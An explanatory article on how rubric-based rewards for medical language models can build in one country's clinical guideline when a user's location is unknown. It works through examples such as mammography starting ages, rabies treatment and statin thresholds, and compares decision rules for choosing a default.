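# Choosing a default clinical guideline for AI rewards when the user's location is unknown

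## Background: rubric rewards, clinical guidelines and a question without a country

A rubric reward is a score, computed from a list of written criteria, that developers use to train a language model. Each criterion describes something a good or bad answer might contain, such as "says that screening starts at age 50", and carries positive or negative points. A grader reads the model's answer and marks each criterion as met or not met. Developers of medical models use this method because most health questions, unlike arithmetic or programming exercises, have no answer that a computer can check automatically.

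Clinical guidelines, which are a body's published recommendations on how to prevent, diagnose or treat a condition, answer many of those questions. But guidelines differ between countries, and people who ask a chatbot a health question do not always mention where they live. If the rubric for such a question still treats one recommendation as correct, the reward contains a default guideline, meaning the one that counts as correct when the user's country is unknown. Developers may choose this default openly, or it may be a silent default, which results from how they set up the training without anyone having chosen or stated it. They could openly choose, for example, the guidance of the World Health Organization (WHO), the recommendation with the best-graded evidence, the most conservative recommendation or the guideline that most of the graders use in their own countries.

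### How a rubric reward works

The best-known medical rubrics are those in HealthBench, a test OpenAI released in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, it contains 5,000 realistic health conversations and 48,562 distinct criteria, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. The doctors who write a rubric's criteria, or grade answers against them, are its physician pool. Some of the conversations came from language models and some from people trying to get a model to make mistakes. *Health-SCORE* (2026) lists HealthBench's seven themes, which include emergency referrals, context seeking and global health.

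The scoring rule, which *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out in detail, is simple. Every criterion *j* has a point value *w<sub>j</sub>* between −10 and 10, never zero. The grader returns *z<sub>j</sub>* = 1 if the answer meets the criterion and *z<sub>j</sub>* = 0 if it does not. The score is the points earned divided by the positive points available:

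$$S = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Negative criteria describe faults, so an answer that meets one loses points. These criteria count in the numerator of the score but not in the denominator, so a bad answer can score below zero, while the best possible answer scores exactly 1. To score a model on the whole test, evaluators average its conversation scores, weighting each conversation equally regardless of how many criteria it has.

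Physicians do little of the marking. An automated grader, itself a language model, receives the answer and the criteria and returns a yes or no for whether the answer meets each criterion. The person who wrote each criterion was responsible for judging whether it was good medicine.

OpenAI published HealthBench as a test, but anything that scores answers can also train a model. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, worked out one way to do it. For each question the model under training writes 16 answers. A second model marks them against that question's rubric, and the scores go to a reinforcement learning algorithm, which adjusts the first model so that the higher-scoring answers become more likely and the lower-scoring ones less so. Then the cycle starts again with new questions. (Their formula differs a little from HealthBench's. They phrase faults as virtues, for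 example "avoids misinformation", so every weight is positive and they divide by the sum of all of them.)

Gunjal and colleagues set aside 1,000 HealthBench conversations for testing and trained a model on about 3,500 of the others, using the physicians' criteria as the reward. The model scored 34.8% on the test conversations, against 23.9% for a model trained on a judge's simple 1-to-10 ratings. Training with rubrics that a language model wrote from a reference answer gave a similar score, 35.9%. The gain is real, but physicians from the same pool wrote the criteria for both the training and test conversations. If those criteria share a slant, a model that learns it will score higher on the test.

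Other groups have built on the idea. *Health-SCORE* condenses HealthBench criteria into 29 general ones for use as rewards. In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) had three language models write criteria independently and kept only those that all three supported. With this and two changes to the scoring and training, they raised a small open model's score on the hard portion of HealthBench from 6.3 to 39.0. They acknowledge that if a criterion for a question is wrong, the judge still measures every sampled answer to that question against it.

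### What a clinical guideline is

Several kinds of organisation write clinical guidelines. The WHO writes them for the world and the European Commission for the European Union. In the United States, the Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), a panel of 16 volunteers, grades screening tests and other preventive services. In England, the National Health Service (NHS) runs screening programmes and invites people to them at fixed ages. Professional societies, such as the American College of Physicians, publish guidance for their members.

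The WHO's position paper on mammography is a fair example of how a clinical guideline is developed. WHO (2014) convened a development group, which chose the outcomes that mattered, including deaths from breast cancer, false alarms, and overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm). The group drew on a systematic review of trials and observational studies, weighed benefits against harms, and considered what health systems of different wealth could sustain. It then labelled each recommendation using GRADE, a widely used system for rating the certainty of medical evidence and the strength of recommendations. Two panels can read the same trials and still disagree when they weigh benefits against harms, because trials cannot establish how many false alarms are worth accepting to avert one death.

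Guidelines can also have legal force. US federal law requires most private health plans to cover services that the USPSTF grades A or B free of charge, as the L.A. Times column *Pink ribbons won’t keep mammograms free. Here's what will* (2026) explains. A US physician who writes "screening starts at 40" is therefore describing what most private plans must cover as well as what the panel recommends.

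How closely medical rubrics follow guidelines is disputed. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, objects that HealthBench does not formally link its criteria to medical evidence, which leaves it unclear whether a "correct" answer is one that an authoritative guideline supports. *Position* (2026) measured the agreement for a related set, HealthBench Professional. Of its 985 clinical criteria, 881 matched a passage in an authoritative guideline, 28 contradicted the guideline, and most of the rest were not covered by it. A language model did the matching, and the researchers, after checking by hand, allowed for an error rate of up to 3%.

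These findings are compatible, because physicians can write criteria that agree with a guideline without recording which one. A match with one guideline also doesn't establish whether another country's guideline recommends the opposite, which is the relevant question here.

Some rubric writers specify a country. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) describe 2,500 Chinese cases with 30 criteria each, which physicians in China wrote based on guidelines and local practice. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) acknowledges as a limitation that its criteria cite mostly British and American guidance, which may not transfer to other health systems.

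### A 43-year-old asks about mammograms

A woman might write that she is 43, has no symptoms and is at average risk of breast cancer. She wants to know when she should have a mammogram, an X-ray that can show a tumour before she could feel it, but she doesn't mention which country she lives in.

Four bodies would give her four different answers, all current as of early December 2026. The American answer is in USPSTF's *Breast Cancer* (2024). The Task Force has had a turbulent time since then and considered no recommendations at any meeting between March 2025 and November 2026. The drafts it considered in November covered cervical cancer, alcohol use and perinatal depression, according to AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026), so the breast screening statement still stands.

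An NHS leaflet for women and the government's *Breast screening programme overview* give the ages for England. The overview also mentions AgeX, a trial of one extra screen between 47 and 49. The European answer is from the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, as they stood in July 2026. The oldest text is the position paper from WHO (2014), which WHO still lists on its website.

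| Body | What it recommends | First routine mammogram for her |
|---|---|---|
| USPSTF, 2024 | Screening every two years from 40 to 74 (grade B) | Now |
| NHS, England | First invitation between 50 and 53, then every three years until 71 | Between 50 and 53 |
| European Commission, July 2026 | No screening at 40–44 (conditional); screening at 45–49, every two or three years (conditional) | At 45 |
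| WHO, 2014 | At 40–49 in well-resourced settings, a programme only as part of rigorous research and monitoring (conditional); in settings with limited resources, no programme (strong) | At 50 if her country is well-resourced and runs an organised programme; possibly never if its health system is weak |

The bodies largely agree that mammograms work. The European panel and the WHO both rate the evidence for women in their early forties as moderate. The WHO's review found that organised programmes cut deaths from breast cancer by around 20% among the women they invite, across all age groups. It also found a narrow balance between benefits and harms, particularly for younger and older women, so modest differences in how a panel values an early diagnosis or a needless biopsy can move the starting age by years.

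Part of the gap arises because some of the bodies are answering a different question from hers. The European and WHO recommendations concern whether a health service should organise screening for women of a certain age and invite them to it. The NHS ages are those at which the service invites women. A rubric writer who turns "WHO recommends against a programme at 40–49" into "tell her not to have a mammogram" is drawing a conclusion that the WHO did not draw.

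Knowing her country would not settle everything either. If she lived in the United States, her doctor might follow the American College of Physicians, whose *Screening for Breast Cancer in Asymptomatic, Average-Risk Adult Females* (2026) advises clinicians to discuss risks and preferences with women aged 40 to 49, and to start mammograms every two years only if the woman wants them after that discussion. HealthDay's *ACP Updates Breast Cancer Screening Recommendations* (2026) reports that the American College of Radiology and the Society of Breast Imaging objected at once and insisted on a mammogram every year from 40. That makes three American recommendations, which differ less from one another than any of them does from the NHS's.

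### How one criterion picks a country

Suppose a physician in Chicago writes three criteria for the woman's question, and a model produces two answers. Answer A is that she should start screening now and repeat it every two years. Answer B is that routine screening starts at 50 and is repeated every three years. Both include the same sentence about false alarms, and neither contains anything dangerous.

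| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that screening starts at 40 | +6 | Met | Not met |
| Explains that screening can do harm, for example through false alarms | +4 | Met | Met |
| Claims that a clear mammogram rules out breast cancer | −5 | Not met | Not met |
| Score | | 10/10 = 1.0 | 4/10 = 0.4 |

The two scores differ only because of the first criterion. The other two would make sense to a doctor anywhere. The first is correct under the USPSTF guideline but wrong under the other three, and the rubric doesn't identify it as American. If the physician had worked in Leeds and written 50 instead of 40, the scores would have been reversed. With the European starting age of 45, both answers would have scored 0.4.

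Zhu and colleagues' scoring could be harsher on Answer B. Their judge gives 0 for a missing point and −1 for a claim that contradicts the criterion. That is a sensible way to penalize medical errors, but here it would treat the English starting age as an error.

Training then acts on the gap. In the algorithm that both Gunjal's and Zhu's groups use, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the absolute score matters less than how an answer compares with its siblings. For answer *i* in a group, the size and direction of the push is

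$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where *R<sub>i</sub>* is the answer's reward and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to *σ* to avoid division by zero.) Take a group of eight, the size in *ConRub-Med*, with four answers like A and four like B. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation about 0.32, so each A gets a push of about +0.94 and each B one of −0.94. Over many such updates the model drifts towards saying 40.

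Giving the starting age fewer points does not change the pushes in this example. If the first criterion is worth 1 point instead of 6, Answer A still scores 1.0 and Answer B rises to 0.8, but the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the gap, so the pushes stay at +0.94 and −0.94. A lower weight does help in real groups, where answers differ in many ways at once, but a physician who gives the age criterion few points still cannot assume that it will have a small effect.

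The process also cannot reverse itself. Once all eight answers say 40 and are otherwise equal, their rewards are identical, every push is zero, and the model learns nothing more from the question under plain GRPO. The calculation never takes the woman's country into account. If she lives in Manchester, the trained model may well tell her that she is three years late for a test, even though the NHS will not invite her to have it for at least another seven years.

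## Which medical questions have answers that depend on the country

The mammogram question is location-sensitive, meaning that its right answer depends on the patient's country or health system. Another question is location-sensitive too if a patient whose age, symptoms, medical history and other details stay the same should get a different answer from a competent doctor in a different country.

Many medical questions have answers that do not depend on the country. Statins, for example, lower cholesterol the same way everywhere. An uncertain answer doesn't necessarily depend on the country either. If nobody has tested a herbal tea for back pain, doctors in Lagos and Leeds both don't know whether it works.

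Some answers change over time within the same country. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) describes a 57-year-old man with mildly raised blood pressure and an 8.4% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. Until 2025, US guidance advised drugs for people like him only if their risk was at least 10%. The main US heart associations then lowered the threshold to 7.5%, so he now qualifies for drugs.

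Counts of location-sensitive questions are rough. *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark* (Hisada, Endo and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to assess whether HealthBench would suit Japan. The model classed 82.1% of the 5,000 conversations as usable without changes, but only 39.1% of the rubric criteria. However, the criteria counts add up to 5,000, while HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, so each label seems to cover all the criteria for one conversation. A set of ten criteria might therefore be labelled as needing changes because one of them mentions an American helpline. The model classed only 3.8% of the sets as incompatible with Japan. The share of conversations with a real clinical conflict is probably between 3.8% (about 190 conversations) and 61%.

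Bergamaschi and colleagues looked for clinical conflicts by comparing the US and international editions of *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for doctors, on 82 topics. They found enough differences to write 731 pairs of cases, about nine per topic. The editions differed on matters such as diagnostic thresholds, first-choice drugs and when to operate. Seven Gemini models then answered both versions of each case and did 11.1 percentage points better on average on the US versions, even though the prompt named the patient's region. Both editions mainly reflect rich countries, so a comparison with guidance from a poorer country might well have found more conflicts.

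### Five reasons why guidelines differ

Local disease rates can reverse the right answer. Suppose a dog bites a man on the hand and breaks the skin. Under the National Centre for Disease Control's *National Guidelines on Rabies Prophylaxis* (2015), doctors in India treat every such bite as a possible rabies exposure, so they wash the wound and immediately start a course of vaccine, together with rabies immunoglobulin (ready-made antibodies). Britain has had no rabies in land animals since 1922, according to the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) *Guidelines on timing of rabies boosters based on antibody levels*. In the table that British doctors use, UKHSA's *Rabies*, a bite from an animal in the "no risk" category needs no rabies treatment.

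Rabies is almost always fatal once symptoms appear, and TravelHealthPro, a British travel health website, puts deaths from dog rabies at about 59,000 a year. Following the British answer could therefore kill a man bitten in Delhi, and following the Indian answer would give a man bitten in Manchester needless injections. The country that matters is the one where the dog lives, which may not be the man's own. A British tourist who was bitten in Delhi and not treated there still needs treatment, even if he asks from Manchester. UKHSA (2025) reminds travellers that their family doctor can arrange treatment they did not start abroad.

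Guidelines also differ because countries have different drugs and tests. The British table lists immunoglobulin from human blood. India makes its own from horse blood and imports the human product, which is expensive. The Indian guideline sets 40 international units per kilogram of body weight for the horse product and 20 for the human one. If a criterion rewards "20 units per kilogram" without naming the product, a nurse who follows that advice with the horse product will give half the dose the patient needs.

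Cost and capacity shaped the Indian guideline too. The cost of injecting rabies vaccine into muscle limited how many people could have it, so in 2006 India's drug regulator approved injection into the skin, which is cheaper and lets the same supply vaccinate more people. A small clinical drawback is that people who take chloroquine for malaria may respond less well to the skin injection, so they still need the vaccine injected into muscle. A health system with plenty of money and vaccine has less reason to accept that complication.

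Two rich countries with access to the same drugs can have different guidelines because their panels weigh benefits and harms differently. Bergamaschi and colleagues give the example of a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes who is otherwise at low risk. US guidelines recommend a statin for everyone aged 40 to 75 with type 2 diabetes. In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) tells doctors to estimate her ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease and routinely offer a statin if it is at least 10%. Her risk is 4.5%, so she would be recommended a statin in the US but not routinely offered one in Britain.

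Suppose, for illustration, that a statin prevents a quarter of cases of cardiovascular disease. Among 1,000 women like her, about 45 would develop the disease within ten years without the drug. The statin would spare about 11 of them, and the other 989 women would take a pill daily for a decade without that benefit. Among 1,000 women at the British threshold of 10% risk, it would spare 25. As with false alarms in breast screening, no one can decide from the figures alone whether 11 is enough to justify treating all 1,000. Cost may play a part here too, because a health service pays for more prescriptions when the threshold is lower.

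Finally, panels may interpret the same evidence differently. If a bat, rather than a dog, bit the British tourist in Delhi, the Indian guideline would advise no rabies treatment, because nobody has conclusively proved that India has bat rabies. But NHS Scotland's *Rabies post exposure risk assessment* puts every bat outside the UK and Ireland in the high-risk group, so the general precaution applies even without that proof. In UKHSA's table, a high-risk bite normally means immunoglobulin and four doses of vaccine for anyone not previously vaccinated, although doctors must also check for specific advice on bats in the country concerned.

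Guideline panels can also disagree about clinical research. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero et al., 2026) compares osteoporosis guidelines from the United States and the German-speaking countries, which draw on the same international research. American doctors combine a bone density scan with a fracture risk tool that has about ten variables. Doctors in the German-speaking countries use bone density, age, sex and about 50 other variables. The same woman could be above the treatment threshold with one method and below it with the other.

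These reasons often overlap, but identifying the main one helps predict what harm a wrong default would do. If disease rates or available drugs explain the difference, the patient may be in danger. If cost explains it, she may lose time looking for a treatment that her clinic does not have. Neither answer to the statin question is dangerous for the 46-year-old, but if she lives in Bristol, a model trained on the American answer would impose a trade-off that an American panel made for Americans. A model trained on the British answer would create the same problem in Boston. If panels read the evidence differently, one of them may be wrong, and a default based on its reading would spread the mistake to every country where people use the model.

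### One right answer, or one for each setting

Researchers who build and test multilingual medical AI disagree about whether answers should vary at all. Bui and colleagues sort this research into two positions. On the consistency view, a correct answer is the same in every language, so a model that answers a question differently in Hindi and English has made a mistake. On the adaptation view, the answer should suit the asker's setting, so some differences are right.

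Consistent answers across languages protect people from getting worse medicine in their own language. Bui and colleagues cite an experiment in which Xu and Hu gave two models the same mental health tasks in Chinese and in English. With Chinese prompts, the models made more stigmatising judgements and underestimated how severe people's depression was. Nobody would defend these errors as a local standard of care, but a developer who accepts every difference between languages as adaptation has no way of spotting them.

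The weakness of this position is the source of its single answer. Two test sets, MedExpQA and CasiMedicos, use translated questions from a Spanish medical licensing exam and treat the Spanish physicians' answers as correct in every language, with no input from physicians in other countries. This is harmless when the question is how a drug works, but when the question is who should take a statin, it applies one country's guideline to everyone. A reward built this way would contain an unstated default, and its builders could sincerely describe it as neutral science.

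A strong argument for adapting answers to the user's country is that it makes them more useful. *Beyond the Rubric* (Dey et al., 2025) tested Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot that answers questions about sexual and reproductive health for women in an underserved community in Mumbai. The chatbot answered 244 of 330 HealthBench questions and scored poorly, partly because some criteria assumed an American user. Asked which fish are safe in pregnancy, it named rohu, katla and pomfret, low-mercury fish that are common in India, but the criterion called for a list of fish from the US market. Asked what a contraceptive coil costs, it explained that Indian public hospitals fit them for free, but the criterion required details of US insurance cover and a price in dollars, which are of little use to a woman in Mumbai even if they are accurate.

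Dey and colleagues give seven examples but no count, so it is unclear how much of the low score came from location. Two of them did the qualitative review, and they worked with the charity that developed the chatbot. One of their examples also shows how adapting answers to a country can go wrong. A woman who had given birth two weeks earlier wrote that she was depressed, cried every day and could not sleep well. She asked for medicines, perhaps herbal ones. Myna Bolo suggested herbal tea, warm milk, meditation and seeing a doctor, and lost points for not mentioning antidepressants such as sertraline. Dey and colleagues defend the answer on the grounds that such drugs are not available in India without a prescription and that the chatbot is not supposed to suggest medication. But sertraline requires a prescription in the United States as well. The answer seems weak for either country, and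 calling it local makes that harder to see. If developers routinely justified such answers as respect for local culture, people in poorer countries would get worse advice.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to when a local fact explains why the answers differ. The rule "Start rabies vaccine at once if dogs there carry the virus; otherwise you don't need it" is correct in every country, and it still adapts, because people in Delhi and Manchester would do different things under it. This doesn't work for the statin question, because nothing about the 46-year-old's body or her pharmacy changes between Boston and Bristol. The rule would have to be "take it if your country's panel thinks the benefit is large enough", which gives her no reason to agree with the panel.

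### What 348 professionals preferred

Bui and colleagues also put the choice to 348 people who work in medicine, language technology or anthropology in Germany, Spain and the United States. The participants read that AI systems sometimes answer the same medical question differently depending on the language, then chose between two opinions. The first was that language should not influence the answer, which should rest only on current scientific knowledge. The second was that language is part of a cultural identity with its own ideas of illness and healing, so the answer should follow that culture's medical practices. Participants could also write in another view. The researchers assigned these replies to one of the two opinions where they could and left out the rest, which made up under 5%.

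| Field | Respondents | Chose consistency (average of the three countries) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 170 | 53.7% |
| Language technology | 121 | 61.2% |
| Anthropology | 57 | 19.2% |

Anthropologists favoured adaptation in all three countries. Among medical respondents, 57% chose adaptation in the United States, 47% in Spain and 35% in Germany. The gap between the American and German medical groups is statistically significant, but the American majority is not. That group had only 53 people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 70%.

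Bui and colleagues suspect that American professionals are more aware of cultural differences. They support this by showing that the share of medical papers indexed under cultural topics is highest in the United States, followed by Spain and then Germany, the same order as in the survey. This is weak evidence, because the order of three countries would match by chance one time in six.

The survey question was about language, not country, which limits its use to a rubric writer. Doctors in Boston, Bristol and Delhi may all use English. A doctor who believes that British patients should get British guidelines could still choose the first opinion, because English does not identify a health system. Eight of the 44 people who left relevant comments objected that language and culture are different things. The most common theme, with 13 comments, was that the medical content should stay the same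 while the way of communicating it adapts, which was not one of the two options.

All the participants were citizens of, or worked in, one of three rich Western countries, and not all the medical participants were doctors. For 32 of the 170, the highest qualification was a school or vocational one. Still, the split is clear enough that a developer cannot claim that the medical profession supports either position. Asking language models instead would not help. When Bui and colleagues had 11 models answer as medical professionals, 83.6% of the replies favoured consistency, about 30 points more than among real medical professionals.

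### When local practice includes traditional medicine

Adaptation is hardest to judge where many people treat illness with herbs. *Africa Health Check* (Nimo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from more than 130 remedy-country pairs across ten African countries. It cites an estimate that roughly 80% of Africa's population relies on traditional herbal medicine for primary care. Each multiple-choice question offers two herbal treatments and two Western ones, and the correct answer is always herbal.

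The researchers kept a remedy only if peer-reviewed studies had found its results and safety comparable to those of an established Western treatment, with no serious safety concerns. If the two really are equivalent, the herbal remedy may well be the better recommendation for someone who trusts it and can easily get it. A model that always prefers the Western drug would then have a bias with no medical justification.

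The test is weak evidence of whether models can adapt. Five medical models given only the four answer options, with no patient or illness described, picked the correct herb 25% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With a full description of the patient, they picked the correct herb 48% to 52% of the time, but they picked the wrong herb almost as often, in 37% to 49% of cases. The smallest model, BioMistral-7B, picked the right herb 49.5% of the time and the wrong one 48.7%. The question template also gave away the category by asking for the most appropriate traditional medicinal plant. A model trained on a reward like this could earn about half the points by choosing any herb on the list.

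Much depends on whether the remedies are as good as the drugs. Nimo and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold in every scenario, and that their measures do not capture potential harm to patients. They introduce adaptation with a question about malaria treatment in Nigeria, where the adapted answer mentions bitter leaf, a widely used plant remedy. Malaria is a poor example. WHO's *The use of non-pharmaceutical forms of Artemisia* rejects any use of *Artemisia* plant material to prevent or treat malaria, although the same plant led to some of the most important malaria drugs. Its concerns about herbal remedies for potentially fatal diseases include inconsistent preparation and dosage and a lack of evidence that they are safe and work. The same concerns apply to bitter leaf, a different plant, which would need strong evidence of its own before a rubric rewarded it.

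The WHO does not dismiss traditional medicine. When African leaders promoted *Artemisia* against COVID-19, its Africa office welcomed research into traditional remedies as long as it met the standards for any other drug candidate, according to Health Policy Watch's *Research into traditional remedies for COVID-19 welcomed by World Health Organization*. A rubric writer could likewise require the same evidence for a herb as for a pill. The 80% estimate describes use, and a remedy's popularity does not mean that a responsible body recommends it.

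This distinction doesn't settle cases where an official body endorses a traditional treatment. The paper introducing CMB, a Chinese medical benchmark that Bui and colleagues discuss, argues that a single medical standard overlooks traditional Chinese medicine. If a national guideline recommends a remedy that panels elsewhere would reject for lack of trials, a reward that follows local guidelines has to credit answers that recommend it. If the reward instead applies one standard of evidence everywhere, it has to mark those answers wrong, and its developers would be overruling that country's health authorities on how to treat their patients.

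## What a default is and how to compare defaults under uncertainty

Developers often do not know which country's health authorities they would be overruling, because the question does not mention a country. The reward may still favour one country's recommendation. Developers can test this by writing several answers to a question that contains no clue to the country, varying only which guideline each answer follows. If the answer that follows one guideline scores higher than every answer that conflicts with it, that guideline is the default guideline for the question.

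The definition applies to one question at a time. A set of rubrics can have an American default for mammograms and a British one for statins, if different physicians wrote the rubrics. A rubric has no default if the conflicting answers score the same.

A silent default meets the same definition as a chosen one and can train a model in the same way, but only a chosen default comes with reasons that critics can examine.

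OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults in general as overridable starting points, a "best guess" for when nobody has specified a preference. A default guideline should likewise give way once the user's location is known. If a rubric still credits "start at 40" after the woman has mentioned her doctor in Leeds, it is treating an American guideline as a universal rule, not a default.

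A rubric that rewards refusing to answer, such as one that gives full marks for "ask your doctor" and none for any starting age, has no default guideline. It can still cause harm. For example, a man bitten by a dog in Delhi may put off a vaccine he needs at once if the AI only tells him to ask his doctor.

A default is a policy for every user whose country is unknown, so choosing one also differs from guessing where a particular user lives. If half of an app's users live in one country, that country is the best guess for any one of them, but a guideline other than that country's may still do less harm overall.

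### Where developers can set a default

The most direct place for a default to appear is the text of a criterion. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from adapting 79 HealthBench conversations to Japan. A user with acute chest pain had written in Brazilian Portuguese, and the rubric gave 9 points for advice to call Brazil's emergency numbers. Machine translation into Japanese removed the clue to the user's country but kept the numbers, and none of 54 answers from 18 models met the translated criterion. After the team replaced the Brazilian numbers with Japan's 119, 48 of the 54 answers met it. The score of one answer, which had sensibly told the user to call 119 and not to drive, rose from 0.51 to 0.84 under the adapted rubric.

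Defaults like this barely change a model's overall score. The average score of the 18 models differed by only 0.027 between the translated and adapted versions, and their ranking hardly changed. But when the automated grader marked identical answers, it reversed its verdict on 17.7% of the reworded criteria, compared with 7.3% of unchanged criteria when it marked them again. For criteria adapted specifically to Japan, the figure was 25.5%.

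When a language model writes the criteria, its instructions can set a default for thousands of rubrics at once. *CLR-voyance* (2026), which trains models for hospital decisions, puts its rules for writing rubrics in a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before anything else. These rules fix the point scale, the arithmetic and the wording. Adding a line such as "follow NICE guidance" would make British guidance the default for every rubric.

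Developers can also state a country in the training prompt, for example by adding "the user lives in India" to each question. The country is then known, so the reward can follow Indian guidelines without a default. But a model that has only been rewarded for Indian answers will probably keep giving them when a prompt doesn't include that line. Developers could reduce this risk by varying the country from prompt to prompt and changing the criteria to match.

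Instructions to the automated grader matter most when a criterion is vague. If a criterion requires "the recommended age for a first mammogram", developers can tell the grader to apply WHO guidance whenever the conversation does not mention a country. Without such an instruction, the grader will apply whichever guideline its own training has made most likely, and that guideline will become the reward's unstated default.

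Finally, whoever deploys the model can set a default in the product. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Fixed rules that no message can override come first, followed by OpenAI's system messages, then instructions from companies that build apps on its models, then those of users. The lowest level contains defaults that a model should drop when the context suggests it, even without an explicit request. (OpenAI calls these defaults "guidelines", but they are unrelated to clinical guidelines.) A default clinical guideline would fit well at that level, because a passing mention of a doctor in Leeds should be enough for the model to drop it.

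### What differs when training sets the default

A product's owner can read, test and replace an instruction in the product. Training leaves only a tendency in the model's weights, which any conflicting instructions later have to overcome.

For *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 cases in which an American society and a non-American one recommend different brain or spine imaging. They gave the cases to three general models, from the United States, France and China, without mentioning a country or guideline. Each model followed the American recommendation in 27 of the 30 cases. Translating the cases into French made little difference.

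Naming a guideline in the prompt worked poorly for non-American guidelines. The models followed them correctly in only 30% to 37% of cases, compared with 77% to 87% for American ones. Attaching the guideline's full text raised the non-American range to between 80% and 90%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers picked cases where guidelines conflict, so the figure of 27 out of 30 does not estimate how often a model gives American advice across medicine.

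Newer models still have this problem. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that Gemini models did 11.1 points better on American cases even when the prompt named the region. Supplying the matching edition of the reference work cut the gap to 5.4 points, while supplying the wrong edition made the answers worse in both regions. Some answers used local vocabulary, such as British emergency numbers, but applied American thresholds, which makes the default harder to notice. In antibiotic prescribing, *GP or ChatGPT?* likewise reports strong results against US guidelines but frequent failures to cite other countries' guidelines accurately.

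None of these experiments shows that rubric rewards caused the American tendency. Bazerbachi and colleagues mainly blame the dominance of American sources in training text, and suggest that human raters who think in terms of US rules strengthen the tendency, but they tested neither explanation. If they are right, a developer who writes rubrics without thinking about countries starts with a model that already leans towards American answers, and neutral criteria will not correct it.

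Users are unlikely to correct a wrong default themselves. Defaults tend to stick even when people can easily reject them. *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules* (Sunstein, 2012) illustrates this with organ donation. About 12% of people consent in Germany, where donors have to opt in, and 99.9% in Austria, where the law presumes consent. This is partly due to inertia and partly because people take a default as a recommendation. Chatbot users can opt out by naming a country, but they have no reason to if they don't know that the answer depends on it.

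### Three health systems and three defaults

Choosing a default means picking one answer to give users in several countries without knowing which country each user is in. Suppose that health systems A, B and C have conflicting guidelines, and the developer is considering A's guideline, B's guideline and a compromise between the two. C's guideline is not an option, perhaps because nobody has translated it. The losses below are invented, and each measures how much worse off a user would be with that option than with an answer that followed their own system's guideline.

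| Default | Loss in A | Loss in B | Loss in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's guideline | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| B's guideline | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Compromise | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In *Reasonable Patient Care Under Uncertainty*, the economist Charles Manski (2018) applies decision theory to similar choices between treatments. He first discards any option that is never better than some other option and sometimes worse. This step eliminates none of the three defaults here, because each is the best of them in one system. Manski argues that several rules for choosing among the remaining options are reasonable, but none is uniquely optimal.

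One of them is to minimise the expected loss, which is the average over all users. If *p<sub>h</sub>* is the share of users in system *h*, and *L(d, h)* is the loss there from default *d*, then

$$E(d) = \sum_h p_h \, L(d,h)$$

With 70% of users in A, 20% in B and 10% in C, the expected loss from A's guideline is 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.2.

Another rule ignores the shares and minimises the worst loss a user in any system could suffer. A third minimises the largest regret. A default's regret is its loss in a system minus the smallest loss any available default would cause in that system. In C, A's guideline has a loss of 10 and the smallest possible loss is 3, so its regret is 7.

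| Default | Expected loss, shares 70/20/10 | Expected loss, shares 50/30/20 | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's guideline | **2.2** | 3.8 | 10 | 7 |
| B's guideline | 3.9 | 3.3 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromise | 3.0 | **3.0** | **3** | **3** |

A's guideline has the lowest expected loss for the first mix of users, and the compromise has the lowest for the second. The best default changes when A's share falls to about 60%. A is still the most common country in the second mix, and therefore the best guess for any one user's location, but its guideline is the worst of the three defaults.

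The worst-loss and regret rules both pick the compromise whatever the shares, but they don't always agree. Suppose all three defaults omit a treatment that only C's guideline includes, which adds 10 points to every loss in C, and suppose B's guideline suits C slightly better than before. The losses in C might then be 20 under A's guideline, 12 under B's and 13 under the compromise. Minimising the worst loss would now select B's guideline, under which users in C lose one point less than under the compromise and users in A lose two more. Minimising regret would still select the compromise. Manski cites the statistician Savage, who called the worst-case rule "ultrapessimistic" but did not extend that criticism to regret. Both rules can select a default that calls for more treatment or less, so neither is cautious in the medical sense.

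A developer may know only roughly what share of users is in each location. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) considers a similar case, in which a clinician knows only that the probability of an illness lies within some range. To minimise the largest possible regret when choosing between two treatments, the clinician should act as if the probability were at the midpoint of that range. Suppose A has between 50% and 80% of the users, and the rest are split two to one between B and C. At the midpoint of 65%, A's guideline has an expected loss of about 2.6 and the compromise still has 3.0, so A's guideline is the better default.

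That conflicts with the table's regret column, although both calculations minimise regret. The table treats one user's country as uncertain, while the midpoint calculation treats the mix of users as uncertain and averages over the users within each mix. A developer who justifies a default as minimising regret needs to specify which calculation they mean.

### When asking beats any default

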